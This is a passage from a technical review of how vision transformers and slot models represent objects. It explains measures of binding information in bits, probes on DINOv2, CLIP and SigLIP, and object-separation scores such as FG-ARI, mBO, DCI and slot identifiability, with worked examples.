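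*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trained separate autoencoders on the register, outlier and ordinary patch tokens of small DINOv2 models. It compares types of token rather than objects, so it doesn't show whether one object's colour and shape are stored separately.

Sparse features also have two limits as evidence about objects. First, single features fail to capture a whole property, according to work by Usha Bhalla and others that Gandhi and colleagues cite. Representing colour would take a group of features, and a feature for red is only one of them. Second, a feature means the same thing in every image, so it can represent "terrier" or "brown" but not one particular terrier, unless it also depends on something like location. A convincing test would be whether any combination of features distinguishes two animals of the same breed after controlling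 for position.

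## Measuring in bits which features belong to which object

A network that stores colour and shape separately can still fail to represent which colour goes with which shape. Same-object probes don't test for this. Huang and colleagues developed a way to measure, in bits, how much of this binding information a representation contains.

### Feature codes and object codes

The measure requires a fixed list of features, such as red, blue, square and circle, and a fixed list of possible objects, each with a different combination of features. Two codes then describe a scene. The feature code $F$ has one entry per feature, which is 1 if anything in the scene has that feature and 0 otherwise. The object code $O$ has one entry per possible object, which is 1 if that object is present.

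| Scene | $F$ (red, blue, square, circle) | $O$ (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and blue circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Red circle and blue square | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

The object code always determines the feature code, because anyone who knows the objects also knows their features. The reverse isn't always true, as these two scenes show.

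Neither code records the number of objects, so two red squares produce the same codes as one unless location is one of the features. A network could therefore have full binding information about a scene without telling its two red squares apart, which means a high score is not evidence that the network separates objects.

### Binding information

Entropy measures uncertainty:

$$H(O) = -\sum_{o} p(o)\log_2 p(o).$$

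It is roughly the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify the object code. If the two scenes above are equally likely, $H(O)$ is 1 bit, because a single question ("Is there a red square?") settles the matter. The conditional entropy $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation $Z$, which could be a [CLS] token. Binding information is the difference between the two, known as the mutual information:

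$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z).$$

If $Z$ only lists the features present, it is the same for both scenes, so $H(O \mid Z)$ is still 1 bit and the binding information is 0. A $Z$ that differs between the scenes can provide the full bit.

However, $I(O;Z)$ also includes information about the features themselves. Suppose that every image shows a single object, which is equally likely to be any of the four. $H(O)$ is then 2 bits, and a list of features provides both of them, although a scene with one object poses no binding problem. Huang and colleagues therefore define a second quantity that leaves out what the features explain:

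$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

The subtraction is valid because $O$ determines $F$, so all information about the features is also information about the objects. The result is 2 − 2 = 0 bits for the single object and 1 − 0 = 1 bit for a representation that distinguishes the two scenes in the table.

Scenes with more possible objects have more bits to find. To compare them, Huang and colleagues divide each quantity by its largest possible value:

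$$\beta = \frac{I(O;Z)}{H(O)}, \qquad \beta^* = \frac{I(O;Z \mid F)}{H(O \mid F)}.$$

None of these definitions assumes that a network stores objects in a particular way. By contrast, *The Binding Problem in Vision Models*, an earlier workshop paper by Huang, Li and colleagues, based a binding score on the angles between the subspaces for different features.

### From a probe's loss to bits

Researchers who generate the images can calculate $H(O)$ by counting the possible scenes. They can't calculate $H(O \mid Z)$ this way, because they don't know how probable each object code is given a particular token. Instead, they train a probe to estimate these probabilities. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log_2 q(o \mid z)$, where $q(o \mid z)$ is the probability that the probe gives to the true object code. This loss equals

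$$L = H(O \mid Z) + D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, and $H(O) - L$ is a lower bound on the binding information.

For example, suppose a token distinguishes the two scenes perfectly, but the probe gives the right scene a probability of only 0.8. The loss is $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$ bits, so the estimate is 0.68 bits, which a better probe would bring closer to the true 1 bit.

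The estimate of $I(O;Z \mid F)$ is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because it subtracts the feature information that a second probe finds. If that probe misses some of the feature information, too little is subtracted and the estimate of binding information is larger.

The probe can't have one output for every possible object code, because 64 possible objects allow up to $2^{64}$ codes. Huang and colleagues therefore predict the objects one after another and give each probe the correct answers for the earlier objects:

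$$q(o \mid z) = \prod_{k} q(o_k \mid o_1, \ldots, o_{k-1}, z).$$

Each probe is given the earlier answers because the objects are not independent. In the two-scene example, a scene with a red square always has a blue circle. If $Z$ contains no information, four separate probes can at best assign each object a probability of 0.5, for a total loss of 4 bits. The estimated binding information would then be 1 − 4 = −3 bits, which is impossible. If each probe is given the earlier answers, the loss is 1 bit for the first object and 0 for the other three, so the estimate is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. In the main experiment, withholding the earlier answers raised the loss of one set of probes from 22.0 to 27.3 bits.

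### Binding information in DINOv2

For this experiment, Huang and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes, using 8 colours and 8 shapes, which give 64 possible objects. For each image they chose 6 colours and 6 shapes at random, then 18 of the 36 possible combinations, making sure that every chosen colour and shape appeared. They placed the objects at random without overlap.

Each choice of colours and shapes allows about 8.06 billion sets of 18 objects, which is 32.9 bits. The test images used 131 such choices, which adds 7.0 bits, so $H(O)$ is 39.9 bits. The training images used different choices, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising them.

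Huang and colleagues trained linear, quadratic and deep probes on the [CLS] token of DINOv2-Large. For the patch tokens, they used an attention probe. It learns a query for each possible object, averages the patch tokens weighted by how well each matches the query, and applies a quadratic probe to the result.

| Probe and input | Loss (bits) | $I(O;Z)$ (bits) | $\beta$ (%) | $I(O;Z \mid F)$ (bits) | $\beta^*$ (%) |
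|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, [CLS] | 34.2 | 5.7 | 14.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Quadratic, [CLS] | 22.0 | 17.9 | 44.9 | 12.5 | 37.9 |
| Deep, [CLS] | 20.6 | 19.4 | 48.5 | 13.9 | 42.4 |
| Attention, patch tokens | 3.1 | 36.8 | 92.2 | 31.0 | 94.1 |

A perfect list of the colours and shapes in each image would provide 7.0 bits, or 17.5 percent of the total. The linear probe recovered less than 7.0 bits from the [CLS] token, while the attention probe recovered nearly the full total from the patch tokens.

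The measure is stricter than accuracy. The deep probe was right for about 90 percent of the possible objects, compared with 71.9 percent for always answering "absent", but it left more than half of the uncertainty about the whole scene unresolved.

The linear probe's 0.8 percent depends on how much feature information is subtracted. For consistency, Huang and colleagues subtracted the 5.4 bits measured with a quadratic probe from the results of all three [CLS] probes. A linear feature probe recovered only 2.6 bits. Subtracting that instead would leave the linear probe with 3.1 bits, or about 9 percent, which is still far below the quadratic result but not close to zero.

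Huang and colleagues conclude that the [CLS] token encodes less than half of the binding information. Their probes can't prove this, because they give only a lower bound and a better probe might recover more. They think little remains mainly because the deep probe, with about 3 million parameters, recovered only 1.5 bits more than the much smaller quadratic one. The token's size doesn't explain the missing information, since a vector of 1,024 numbers has ample room for 40 bits. DINOv2's training may do little to reward including every combination of colour and shape from a crowded image in the token.

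### What the quadratic structure suggests

A summary vector could contain binding information that only a quadratic probe can read. Suppose, for example, that one part of the vector records whether something red is on the left and whether something red is on the right, and another part does the same for squares.

| Scene (left, right) | Red | Square | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
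| Blue circle, red square | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Blue square, red circle | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The dot product of the two parts is 1 exactly when the scene contains a red square. A linear probe can't detect this, because the vectors of the first two scenes add up to (1, 1, 1, 1), and so do those of the last two. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average for scenes with a red square as for scenes without one.

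Huang and colleagues tested for this kind of structure by making objects share parts of their probes. The probe for a red square computes

$$x^\top U_{\text{red}}^\top V_{\text{square}}\, x + b,$$

where $x$ contains the token and the earlier answers. It uses the same $U_{\text{red}}$ as the probe for a red circle and the same $V_{\text{square}}$ as the probe for a blue square. This version had a sixth of the parameters, but its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. The [CLS] token therefore seems to contain one projection for each colour and one for each shape, and their agreement indicates that the two belong to one object. The experiment doesn't reveal whether location links them, as in the made-up code, or something else.

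It also doesn't show that the code extends to new combinations of features, because the probes had seen each of the 64 objects during training, although the test images contained new sets of them. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) tested new combinations by trying to predict a scene's summary vector in CLIP and DINOv2 from its colours and shapes, using a rule that multiplies a learned vector for each colour and shape. For combinations left out of training, linear probes could read the right colours and shapes from the predicted vectors, but almost never the right objects. More flexible predictors did little better, with object accuracy of at most 17 percent for CLIP's images and 10 percent for DINOv2's. The multiplicative rule worked well in small transformers that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch and that could bind features in new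 combinations.

The pretrained models may therefore have learned many combinations individually instead of following a general rule for combining colour and shape. One could test this with Huang and colleagues' shared probe by learning $U_{\text{red}}$ only from red objects that aren't square and $V_{\text{square}}$ only from squares that aren't red, then using both to detect red squares.

Uselis and colleagues also found that a summary vector is approximately the sum of one vector per object. In DINOv2, such sums explained 85 percent of the variance on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with simple solids. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave almost the vector of the edited scene. Linear probes can read objects from such a sum. Huang and colleagues may have got a poor linear result because their scenes contained eighteen objects, while these contained two. The vectors for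 a red square and a red circle overlap because both include red, and adding more objects to the sum probably makes their contributions harder to separate. Even with two objects, edits worked less well when the objects shared a colour or shape.

### How much the attention probe does itself

The pixels of these images contain all 39.9 bits, because no object hides another. A network can't add information about the objects to its input, so each layer can only keep or lose that information. At 92.2 percent, the patch tokens have evidently kept most of it in a form that an attention probe can decode, but this doesn't mean that DINOv2 has computed which features belong together.

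This probe searches the tokens for a given combination of features. Suppose its query for red squares gives a token one point for red and one for square. A red square gets two points, while red circles and blue squares get one. If the softmax is sharp, the weighted average consists mostly of the red square's token, and the quadratic step confirms that both features are there. If there is no red square, the average mixes red circles with blue squares, and the quadratic step has to detect the mixture. Huang and colleagues found that the highest attention weight almost always fell on the target object when it was present.

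The probe therefore selects the location, and the features at that location belong together because they are in the same token. The probe could do this with any representation that keeps local colour and shape in place, even if the network had never linked them. Huang and colleagues don't report running the attention probe on an untrained network or directly on the pixels of each patch.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of a probe on an untrained network can greatly change how the result is interpreted. On rendered scenes with two coloured animals, Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on summary vectors and counted a scene as correct only if both objects scored higher than every absent object. The probes got 88 percent of scenes right with CLIP and 79 percent with DINOv2, but also 71 percent with an untrained network.

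*Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) examined the same gap between summaries and patch tokens in SigLIP. Each image contained a small target among 10 to 50 other objects, some with the target's colour and others with its shape. A probe had to name the target's colour and shape from six possibilities. The researchers then swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which kept the image's overall set of colours and shapes the same. An answer counted only if the probe was right both before and after the swap.

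| What the classifier receives | Both answers right (%) |
|---|---|
| Average of all patch tokens, or SigLIP's own summary | at most 3.5 |
| Average weighted by one learned query | 93.5 |
| Average of the tokens on the target | 99.3 |
| Chance | 2.8 |

The summaries worked almost perfectly when the target was the only object in the image, so SigLIP can recognise it. The problem is that the target's signal is diluted when there are other objects. If the swap changes $M$ of $N$ patch tokens, the average of all tokens changes by only $M/N$ of the average change in those $M$, or 0.7 percent for 4 of 576 tokens. Every other object also affects the average. In both kinds of summary, changing the irrelevant objects had 7 to 15 times as much effect as changing the target, compared with about 0.3 times with the learned query.

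Patch tokens were much less informative on photographs than on simple shapes, where their score was nearly perfect. Michalkiewicz and colleagues had classifiers name the colours of two objects of the same category, such as the upper and the lower animal in a picture. Classifiers that used a summary got both right for about 4 percent of pairs, compared with 2.3 percent for a classifier that saw only the question. A query derived from the question raised this to 17 percent. Averaging the tokens inside the correct box still gave only 33 percent, so finding the object was not the only difficulty. Some colours may also have been ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

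### More features, occlusion and photographs

Huang and colleagues also measured binding information in more varied scenes, using the [CLS] token joined to the average of all patch tokens. The results therefore describe the binding information that survives in this summary, and the patch tokens themselves might score much higher.

In one test, they varied the numbers of colours and shapes from 1 to 7 each and measured $\beta^*$ for CLIP. With two of each, $H(O \mid F)$ is well under 1 bit because the features usually determine the objects, but it rises to about 43 bits with seven of each. As the scenes became more complex, CLIP's summary captured more bits of binding information but a smaller share of the total. In the largest scenes it captured about 20 bits, or 47.7 percent.

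To vary occlusion, they rendered CLEVR scenes from five camera heights. A low camera makes objects hide each other more. These are the results for DINOv2-Large:

| Camera height | $I(O;Z \mid F)$ (bits) | $\beta^*$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (most occlusion) | 5.8 | 45.0 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 51.1 |
| 1.8 | 6.9 | 53.3 |
| 2.5 | 7.1 | 55.4 |
| 3.2 (least occlusion) | 7.6 | 58.7 |

The trend is clear, but moving the camera changes more than how much objects hide each other. From a low angle, a cylinder also has nearly the same outline as a cube. When an object is almost completely hidden, the image may not contain enough information to identify it. Even a perfect observer would then score below 100 percent, so part of the drop in score may not be a failure of the model.

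Occlusion can make it harder to determine which features an object has, even when it leaves patch grouping intact. The result therefore need not conflict with Singal's finding that occlusion hardly affected same-object decoding once objects were matched on size. Singal used pairs of visible patches, and the hidden part of an object has no patches to test. If a red cube covers most of a grey cube and leaves three grey patches visible, a probe may link those patches perfectly even if they show too little to distinguish the grey cube from a cylinder. Matching on size also removes one of the main ways in which occlusion does harm, since a partly hidden object has less visible area. Finally, Singal tested individual patch tokens, while Huang and colleagues tested a summary, in which a small visible fragment contributes little to the average.

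For photographs, Huang and colleagues used about 50,000 images from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed labels for objects and their attributes. They paired the 20 most common kinds of object with either 20 colours or the 20 most common attributes. The table gives $\beta^*$ in percent.

| Model | Coloured shapes (7 × 7) | CLEVR | Photographs, colours | Photographs, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
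| DINOv2-Large | 41.8 | 61.0 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| CLIP-Large, 224 pixels | 47.7 | 68.1 | 45.8 | 39.9 |
| CLIP-Large, 336 pixels | 56.4 | 68.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 |

The scores for photographs are similar to those for coloured shapes, but less reliable. Huang and colleagues couldn't count all possible photographs, so they estimated $H(O \mid F)$ by assuming that objects occur independently of each other. Some objects often appear together, so this assumption probably overstates the uncertainty. That would raise $\beta^*$, because the probe would be credited with resolving uncertainty that didn't exist. Missing labels are another problem, because an object with no recorded attribute gets "not annotated" as one of its features.

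Raising CLIP's resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increases the number of patches from 256 to 576. The score rose by 8.7 points for coloured shapes and 5.7 for attributes in photographs, but by less than one point in the other two tests. Huang and colleagues suggest that finer patches support binding better. The large gain on coloured shapes, where up to 24 objects share one image, fits this explanation, but the gains on the other tests are too uneven to establish a general effect.

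CLIP beat DINOv2 in three of the four tests at the lower resolution, although DINOv2 did better at same-object decoding in Li and colleagues' experiments. Both rankings can be correct. CLIP learns from captions that often mention an object together with its colour, which may lead it to include such combinations in its summary. But matching captions doesn't require CLIP to mark precisely which patches lie on the same object.

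### Fixed vocabularies and unused information

The number of bits depends on the chosen list of features and objects. If the list contains only colours and shapes, a model gets no credit for binding texture or pose to the right object. The framework also requires discrete features, so it has to divide a gradual change from red to orange into categories. Two results in bits are therefore comparable only if they come from the same kind of scene and the same list. Dividing by the maximum doesn't fully solve this.

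Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their probes measure decodable information, which the model may not use. According to Uselis and colleagues, for example, probes can recover objects from CLIP's image vectors, but CLIP compares images with captions by cosine similarity, which often fails to distinguish a red square and a blue circle from a red circle and a blue square. A vision-language model, which passes patch tokens to a language model, could in principle search them as the attention probe does. But *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models still make mistakes on basic tasks with several objects, so it isn't enough for the tokens to contain the information.

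## Scores for models that give each object its own slot

Researchers developed the most explicit disentanglement scores for slot models, which have a separate vector for each object. Measuring binding information in bits doesn't require such vectors, and some of the slot-model scores also work on the patch tokens of a plain vision transformer.

### How slots compete for patches

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, which many later slot models use. Slot attention groups an image's feature vectors, one for each location, into a small number of slots. All slots start as random draws from one distribution, so none is reserved for a particular position or type of object.

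Each slot $s$ has a query $q_s$, and each location $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. In ordinary attention, the weights for one query sum to 1 over the locations it reads from. Slot attention instead makes the weights for one location sum to 1 over the slots:

$$a_{is} = \frac{\exp(q_s^\top k_i/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_t \exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{D})}, \qquad u_s = \frac{\sum_i a_{is}\,v_i}{\sum_i a_{is}},$$

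where $D$ is the length of the queries and keys. A slot can gain weight at a location only if the other slots lose it, which is why researchers speak of competition. The update $u_s$ is the average of the values, weighted by the slot's share of each location. Suppose two slots have these weights:

| Location | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left zebra's ear | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Left zebra's leg | 0.7 | 0.3 |
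| Right zebra's ear | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The weights of slot 1 add up to 1.6, and dividing them by this total gives 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. Its update therefore comes almost entirely from the left zebra. A small recurrent network blends the update with the slot's previous vector. The new slots produce new queries, and the slots compete again. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds.

The model learns by reconstructing the image. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, and the sum of the pictures, weighted by their masks, has to match the original. This worked very well on simple rendered scenes but not on photographs.

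### Slots on top of frozen DINO features

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) introduced DINOSAUR, which applies slot attention to the patch tokens of a frozen DINO network. Its decoder reconstructs these tokens instead of the pixels. A model can greatly reduce its pixel error just by matching colours, which are a poor guide to objects in photographs. DINO's tokens vary less within an object, so one slot can reconstruct many of an object's tokens. The choice of target seems to matter most, since the masks turned into stripes when the model kept the DINO encoder but reconstructed pixels.

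The simpler of DINOSAUR's two decoders copies each slot to every patch position and adds a code for the position. An MLP then outputs a predicted token $\hat y_{is}$ and a score $\alpha_{is}$ for how strongly slot $s$ claims patch $i$. The masks $m_{is}$ come from a softmax over slots:

$$y_i = \sum_s m_{is}\,\hat y_{is}, \qquad m_{is} = \frac{\exp(\alpha_{is})}{\sum_t \exp(\alpha_{it})}.$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $y_i$ and the original token. The other decoder is a transformer that predicts each token from all the slots and the preceding tokens. Its attention to the slots provides the masks. This decoder reconstructs the tokens more accurately but more often puts several objects of the same category into one slot.

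### Scoring the masks

FG-ARI, the foreground adjusted Rand index, compares two groupings of the foreground pixels, one by true object and one by predicted mask. Of all $N$ pairs of foreground pixels, let $T$ be the number that share a true object, $M$ the number that share a mask, and $B$ the number that share both. Then

$$\text{FG-ARI} = \frac{B - TM/N}{\tfrac12(T+M) - TM/N},$$

where $TM/N$ is the value of $B$ that one would expect from random groups of the same sizes. Take two zebras of four patches each, and suppose one mask covers the left zebra plus one patch of the right, while the other covers the remaining three. There are 28 pairs, with $T = 12$, $M = 13$ and $B = 9$. The expected value is 5.57, and the score is (9 − 5.57) / (12.5 − 5.57) ≈ 0.49. A single misplaced patch out of eight halves the score.

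Mean best overlap (mBO) takes the best-fitting predicted mask $P_s$ for each of the $K$ true objects $G_k$ and averages the overlaps:

$$\text{mBO} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_s\, \text{IoU}(G_k, P_s).$$

These are scores, in percent, on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes with 3 to 10 realistic objects:

| Method | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid of blocks | 43.8 | 27.5 |
| Slot attention, reconstructing pixels | 43.8 | 26.2 |
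| DINO tokens grouped by k-means clustering | 48.9 | 38.5 |
| DINOSAUR | 68.6 | 39.1 |

The grid does not depend on the image, yet it scores as well as slot attention. The correction for chance only accounts for random groupings, and compact blocks do better than random because neighbouring pixels usually share an object. A useful comparison therefore needs a grid baseline as well as a random one. Plain clustering of DINO's tokens nearly matches DINOSAUR's mBO, except on more crowded scenes, where DINOSAUR leads by 35.5 to 23.6.

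FG-ARI ignores background pixels, so a mask that covers a zebra and an equal area of grass scores the same as one that follows the zebra's outline, although its IoU is 0.5 instead of 1. In a constructed example from *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026), where the background was split into fragments, FG-ARI was 0.958 and the same index over all pixels was 0.310. But the index over all pixels can be high despite errors on the objects when the background is large and well segmented. In another of the paper's examples, it was 0.939 for an object split into pieces, while mBO was 0.381.

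If an image has one object, all pairs share the true object, so $T = N$ and $B = M$. The numerator is then zero for any prediction that splits the object, even if only one pixel is in the wrong mask. A prediction that doesn't split it gives 0/0, which counts as 1 by convention. A single mask over the whole image therefore gets a perfect score if there is one object and zero if there are several. *SPOT* (2023) reports that this trivial mask averages 49.9 on PASCAL VOC, which suggests that about half of the test images have one labelled object. The best of seven real methods in *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) scored 25.6.

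Large objects also dominate FG-ARI, because an object with ten times as many pixels has about a hundred times as many pixel pairs. On KITTI, a set of street scenes, DINOSAUR scored 70.3 on FG-ARI but 19.4 on mBO, which weights all objects equally. It found the nearby cars but merged the small, distant ones with the houses behind them.

Mean best overlap has a different weakness. The same mask can be the best match for several objects, so one mask that exactly covers two equally large zebras still gets 0.5 for each. The class version of the score, which merges all zebras into one true region, gives it 1. The difference between the two versions can reveal this kind of merging, as in DINOSAUR's results on COCO:

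| Decoder | FG-ARI | mBO, instances | mBO, classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 40.5 | 27.7 | 30.9 |
| Transformer | 34.1 | 31.6 | 39.7 |

*SPOT* recommends relying more on overlap scores than on FG-ARI. That seems right for segmentation but could mislead for object separation. The transformer decoder has the higher mBO on instances, probably because its masks fit more tightly, even though it merges similar objects more often. I would report both scores and check them on images with repeated objects. DINOSAUR's researchers did this with rendered scenes that contained several copies of one object. The version with the MLP decoder had an FG-ARI of 68.1 on these scenes and 68.6 on ordinary ones, so its slots evidently separate identical objects and not just categories.

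The scores also add to the evidence that MAE represents individual objects. When DINOSAUR used the MLP decoder and frozen encoders, its FG-ARI on COCO was highest with MAE (42.3), ahead of DINO (40.5) and two other self-supervised models. With the transformer decoder, MAE had the lowest average score of the four, though its score varied a lot between runs.

### Why good masks do not prove clean vectors

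A mask shows which patches a slot helps to reconstruct, but not everything the slot contains. The left zebra's slot could also store the right zebra's position, and the masks would stay perfect if the decoder ignored that information. DINOSAUR's slots can also mix objects because they are built from DINO's tokens, and attention has already spread information between those tokens. A slot may therefore contain information about the right zebra even if it reads only from patches on the left one.

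Poor masks don't prove that the vectors are mixed. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a model without slot attention that performed about as well overall as specialised slot models. To find each vector's region, the researchers swapped the vector into other scenes and averaged the changes in the output image. The resulting masks overlapped less well with the objects on CLEVR, probably because each vector also included the background, which was the same in every scene.

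### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

Several scores for the slot vectors build on DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), a framework that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. DCI needs scenes with known properties, so researchers mostly use rendered scenes.

The first step is to train a predictor for each property, such as colour or size, with all dimensions of the vector as input. The next is to record the importance $R_{ij}$ of dimension $i$ for predicting property $j$. In a linear predictor, this can be the absolute value of a weight. Dividing the importances of one dimension by their sum gives its shares $p_{ij}$, and dividing those for one property by their sum gives $q_{ij}$. With $F$ properties and $L$ dimensions, the scores are

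$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{F} p_{ij}\log_F p_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} q_{ij}\log_L q_{ij}.$$

Disentanglement and completeness are each one minus an entropy, scaled so that the largest possible entropy is 1. Disentanglement $D_i$ is 1 if a dimension helps to predict only one property, and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. Completeness $C_j$ is 1 if a property depends on a single dimension. The overall scores are weighted averages of these values. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. The other two scores mean little without it, because a vector with only a faint trace of colour in one dimension could still score perfectly on both.

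*Efficient Iterative Amortized Inference for Learning Symmetric and Disentangled Multi-Object Representations* (Emami, He and colleagues, 2021) uses DCI to compare slot attention with its own model, EfficientMORL, on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects. Slot attention separated the objects almost perfectly, with an FG-ARI of 98.3 in the four of five runs that succeeded, compared with 96.2 for EfficientMORL. But its DCI scores were lower, at 0.46 for disentanglement, 0.38 for completeness and 0.34 for informativeness, compared with 0.63, 0.63 and 0.46 for EfficientMORL. Slot attention did not give each property its own dimension, and varying one dimension of a slot sometimes changed the object's shape, material and colour together.

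DCI measures only individual dimensions, so it misses properties that become separate after a rotation, which intervention accuracy can detect. A low DCI score therefore does not by itself show that slot attention mixes the properties.

### Applying the same idea to whole objects

In *Slot Contrastive Networks*, Racah and Chandar (2020) adapted DCI to measure how well slots separate objects. They trained linear models to predict each object's coordinates from all the slots together, then averaged the feature importances within each slot. Slot compactness measures whether one slot holds all the information about an object, and slot modularity measures whether a slot holds information about only one object.

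Suppose the importances for two zebras are as follows:

| Object | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left zebra | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Right zebra | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The left zebra's compactness is

$$1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53,$$

and the right zebra's is about 0.12, which gives an average of 0.32. For modularity, the shares run down the columns. Slot 1 has shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and scores 0.19, while slot 2 has shares of 0.125 and 0.875 and scores 0.46.

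The score drops quickly when importance is split between slots. The right zebra gets only 0.12 even though 70 percent of the importance lies in one slot. The score also depends on the number of slots. An object spread evenly over two slots scores 0 if the model has only two, but $1 - \log_6 2 \approx 0.61$ if it has six. Researchers therefore can't directly compare the scores of models with different numbers of slots.

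Racah and Chandar tested their slot contrastive network on 20 Atari games. CSWM is an earlier slot model, and the supervised model learned to predict one object's position from each slot.

| Model | Accuracy of coordinates ($R^2$) | Modularity | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.39 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Slot contrastive network | 0.45 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| CSWM | 0.45 | 0.041 | 0.304 |
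| Supervised | 0.84 | 0.198 | 0.266 |

The two slot models predict coordinates equally well, but CSWM is about 20 times as compact. The accuracy of a probe on all the slots together evidently doesn't measure how a model divides objects between them. CSWM also has low modularity, which shows why compactness and modularity are both needed. A model that puts every object into the same slot is perfectly compact but not modular at all.

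Even the supervised model scores far below 1, so a low value is hard to interpret. One possible reason for its low score is that the size of a linear weight depends on the input's scale as well as its importance. Another is that the objects in a game move together, so one object's position helps predict another's.

Dang-Nhu (2021), in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, measured object separation and property disentanglement with one importance matrix. Its rows are the dimensions of each slot, and its columns are the properties of each object. Here is a made-up case with two slots and two objects:

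| | Object 1, colour | Object 1, shape | Object 2, colour | Object 2, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, dimension 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slot 1, dimension 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Slot 2, dimension 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slot 2, dimension 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding up the entries for each pair of slot and object gives a smaller matrix, which Dang-Nhu calls a projection. Slot 1 has a total importance of 2 for object 1 and 0 for object 2, and slot 2 has the reverse, so the object-level score is 1. Adding up the entries for each pair of dimension number and property instead gives a total of 1 for every pair. Dimension 1 is therefore as important for shape as for colour, and the property-level score is 0.

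Suppose dimension 1 of each slot stores the colour of both objects and dimension 2 stores the shape of both. The object-level score is then 0 and the property-level score is 1. Ordinary DCI disentanglement is 0.5 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a model that separates objects from one that separates only their properties.

A predictor can't work if the left zebra is in slot 1 in one image and in slot 4 in the next. Dang-Nhu therefore alternates between fitting the predictor to all images and reordering the slots in each image to reduce the predictor's error. The resulting order agreed with the order from matching masks in 62 percent of images, compared with 0.83 percent by chance. Matching slots is thus often ambiguous, and errors in it can affect the score.

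On simple two-dimensional scenes, the object-level score and the mask score ranked the models differently. IODINE, an older slot model, had a low FG-ARI but separated objects well in its vectors. Removing the training terms that encourage disentanglement tended to improve the masks and worsen the object-level score. Dang-Nhu compared only three architectures, but the result fits the argument that masks and vectors can differ in quality.

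### The slot identifiability score

A slot can contain information about an object and still have an importance of zero, because a predictor with access to all slots may use a more informative one. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) instead test each slot on its own.

One way to score these models is to train a non-linear predictor from each slot to the properties of each true object and record its $R^2$. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing of slots and objects with the highest total $R^2$. Picking the best pair first can give a lower total. For example, suppose slot 1 has an $R^2$ of 0.9 for object A and 0.8 for object B, while slot 2 has 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. Pairing slot 1 with A first gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while the other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

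A slot that contains the entire scene would predict its own object perfectly. Brady and colleagues therefore take each slot's $R^2$ for its own object, subtract its highest $R^2$ for any other object, and average the differences over the slots.

| | Left zebra | Right zebra | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Slot 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The slot identifiability score in this example is 0.725. It measures only object separation, so a slot can still get the maximum score if it mixes its object's colour and shape in a way that a non-linear predictor can undo. When the slots have no fixed order, the method has to pair slots with objects again for each image during training.

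Brady and colleagues trained slot attention, MONet (another slot model) and a simpler autoencoder on images with two to four coloured shapes, then computed the score for each model. The value subtracted in the score was above zero for all three, so their slots contained information about other objects. Each slot had 16 dimensions and each shape had only five properties, which left plenty of room for this extra information.

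### Compositional contrast and guarantees of separation

Brady and colleagues also test the decoder. If the slots are separate, each pixel should change in response to at most one of them. For a decoder $f$ with slots $z_1$ to $z_K$, the compositional contrast adds up the violations over all pixels $n$ and all pairs of slots:

$$C_{\text{comp}} = \sum_n \sum_{k<j} \left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}\right\|\left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}\right\|.$$

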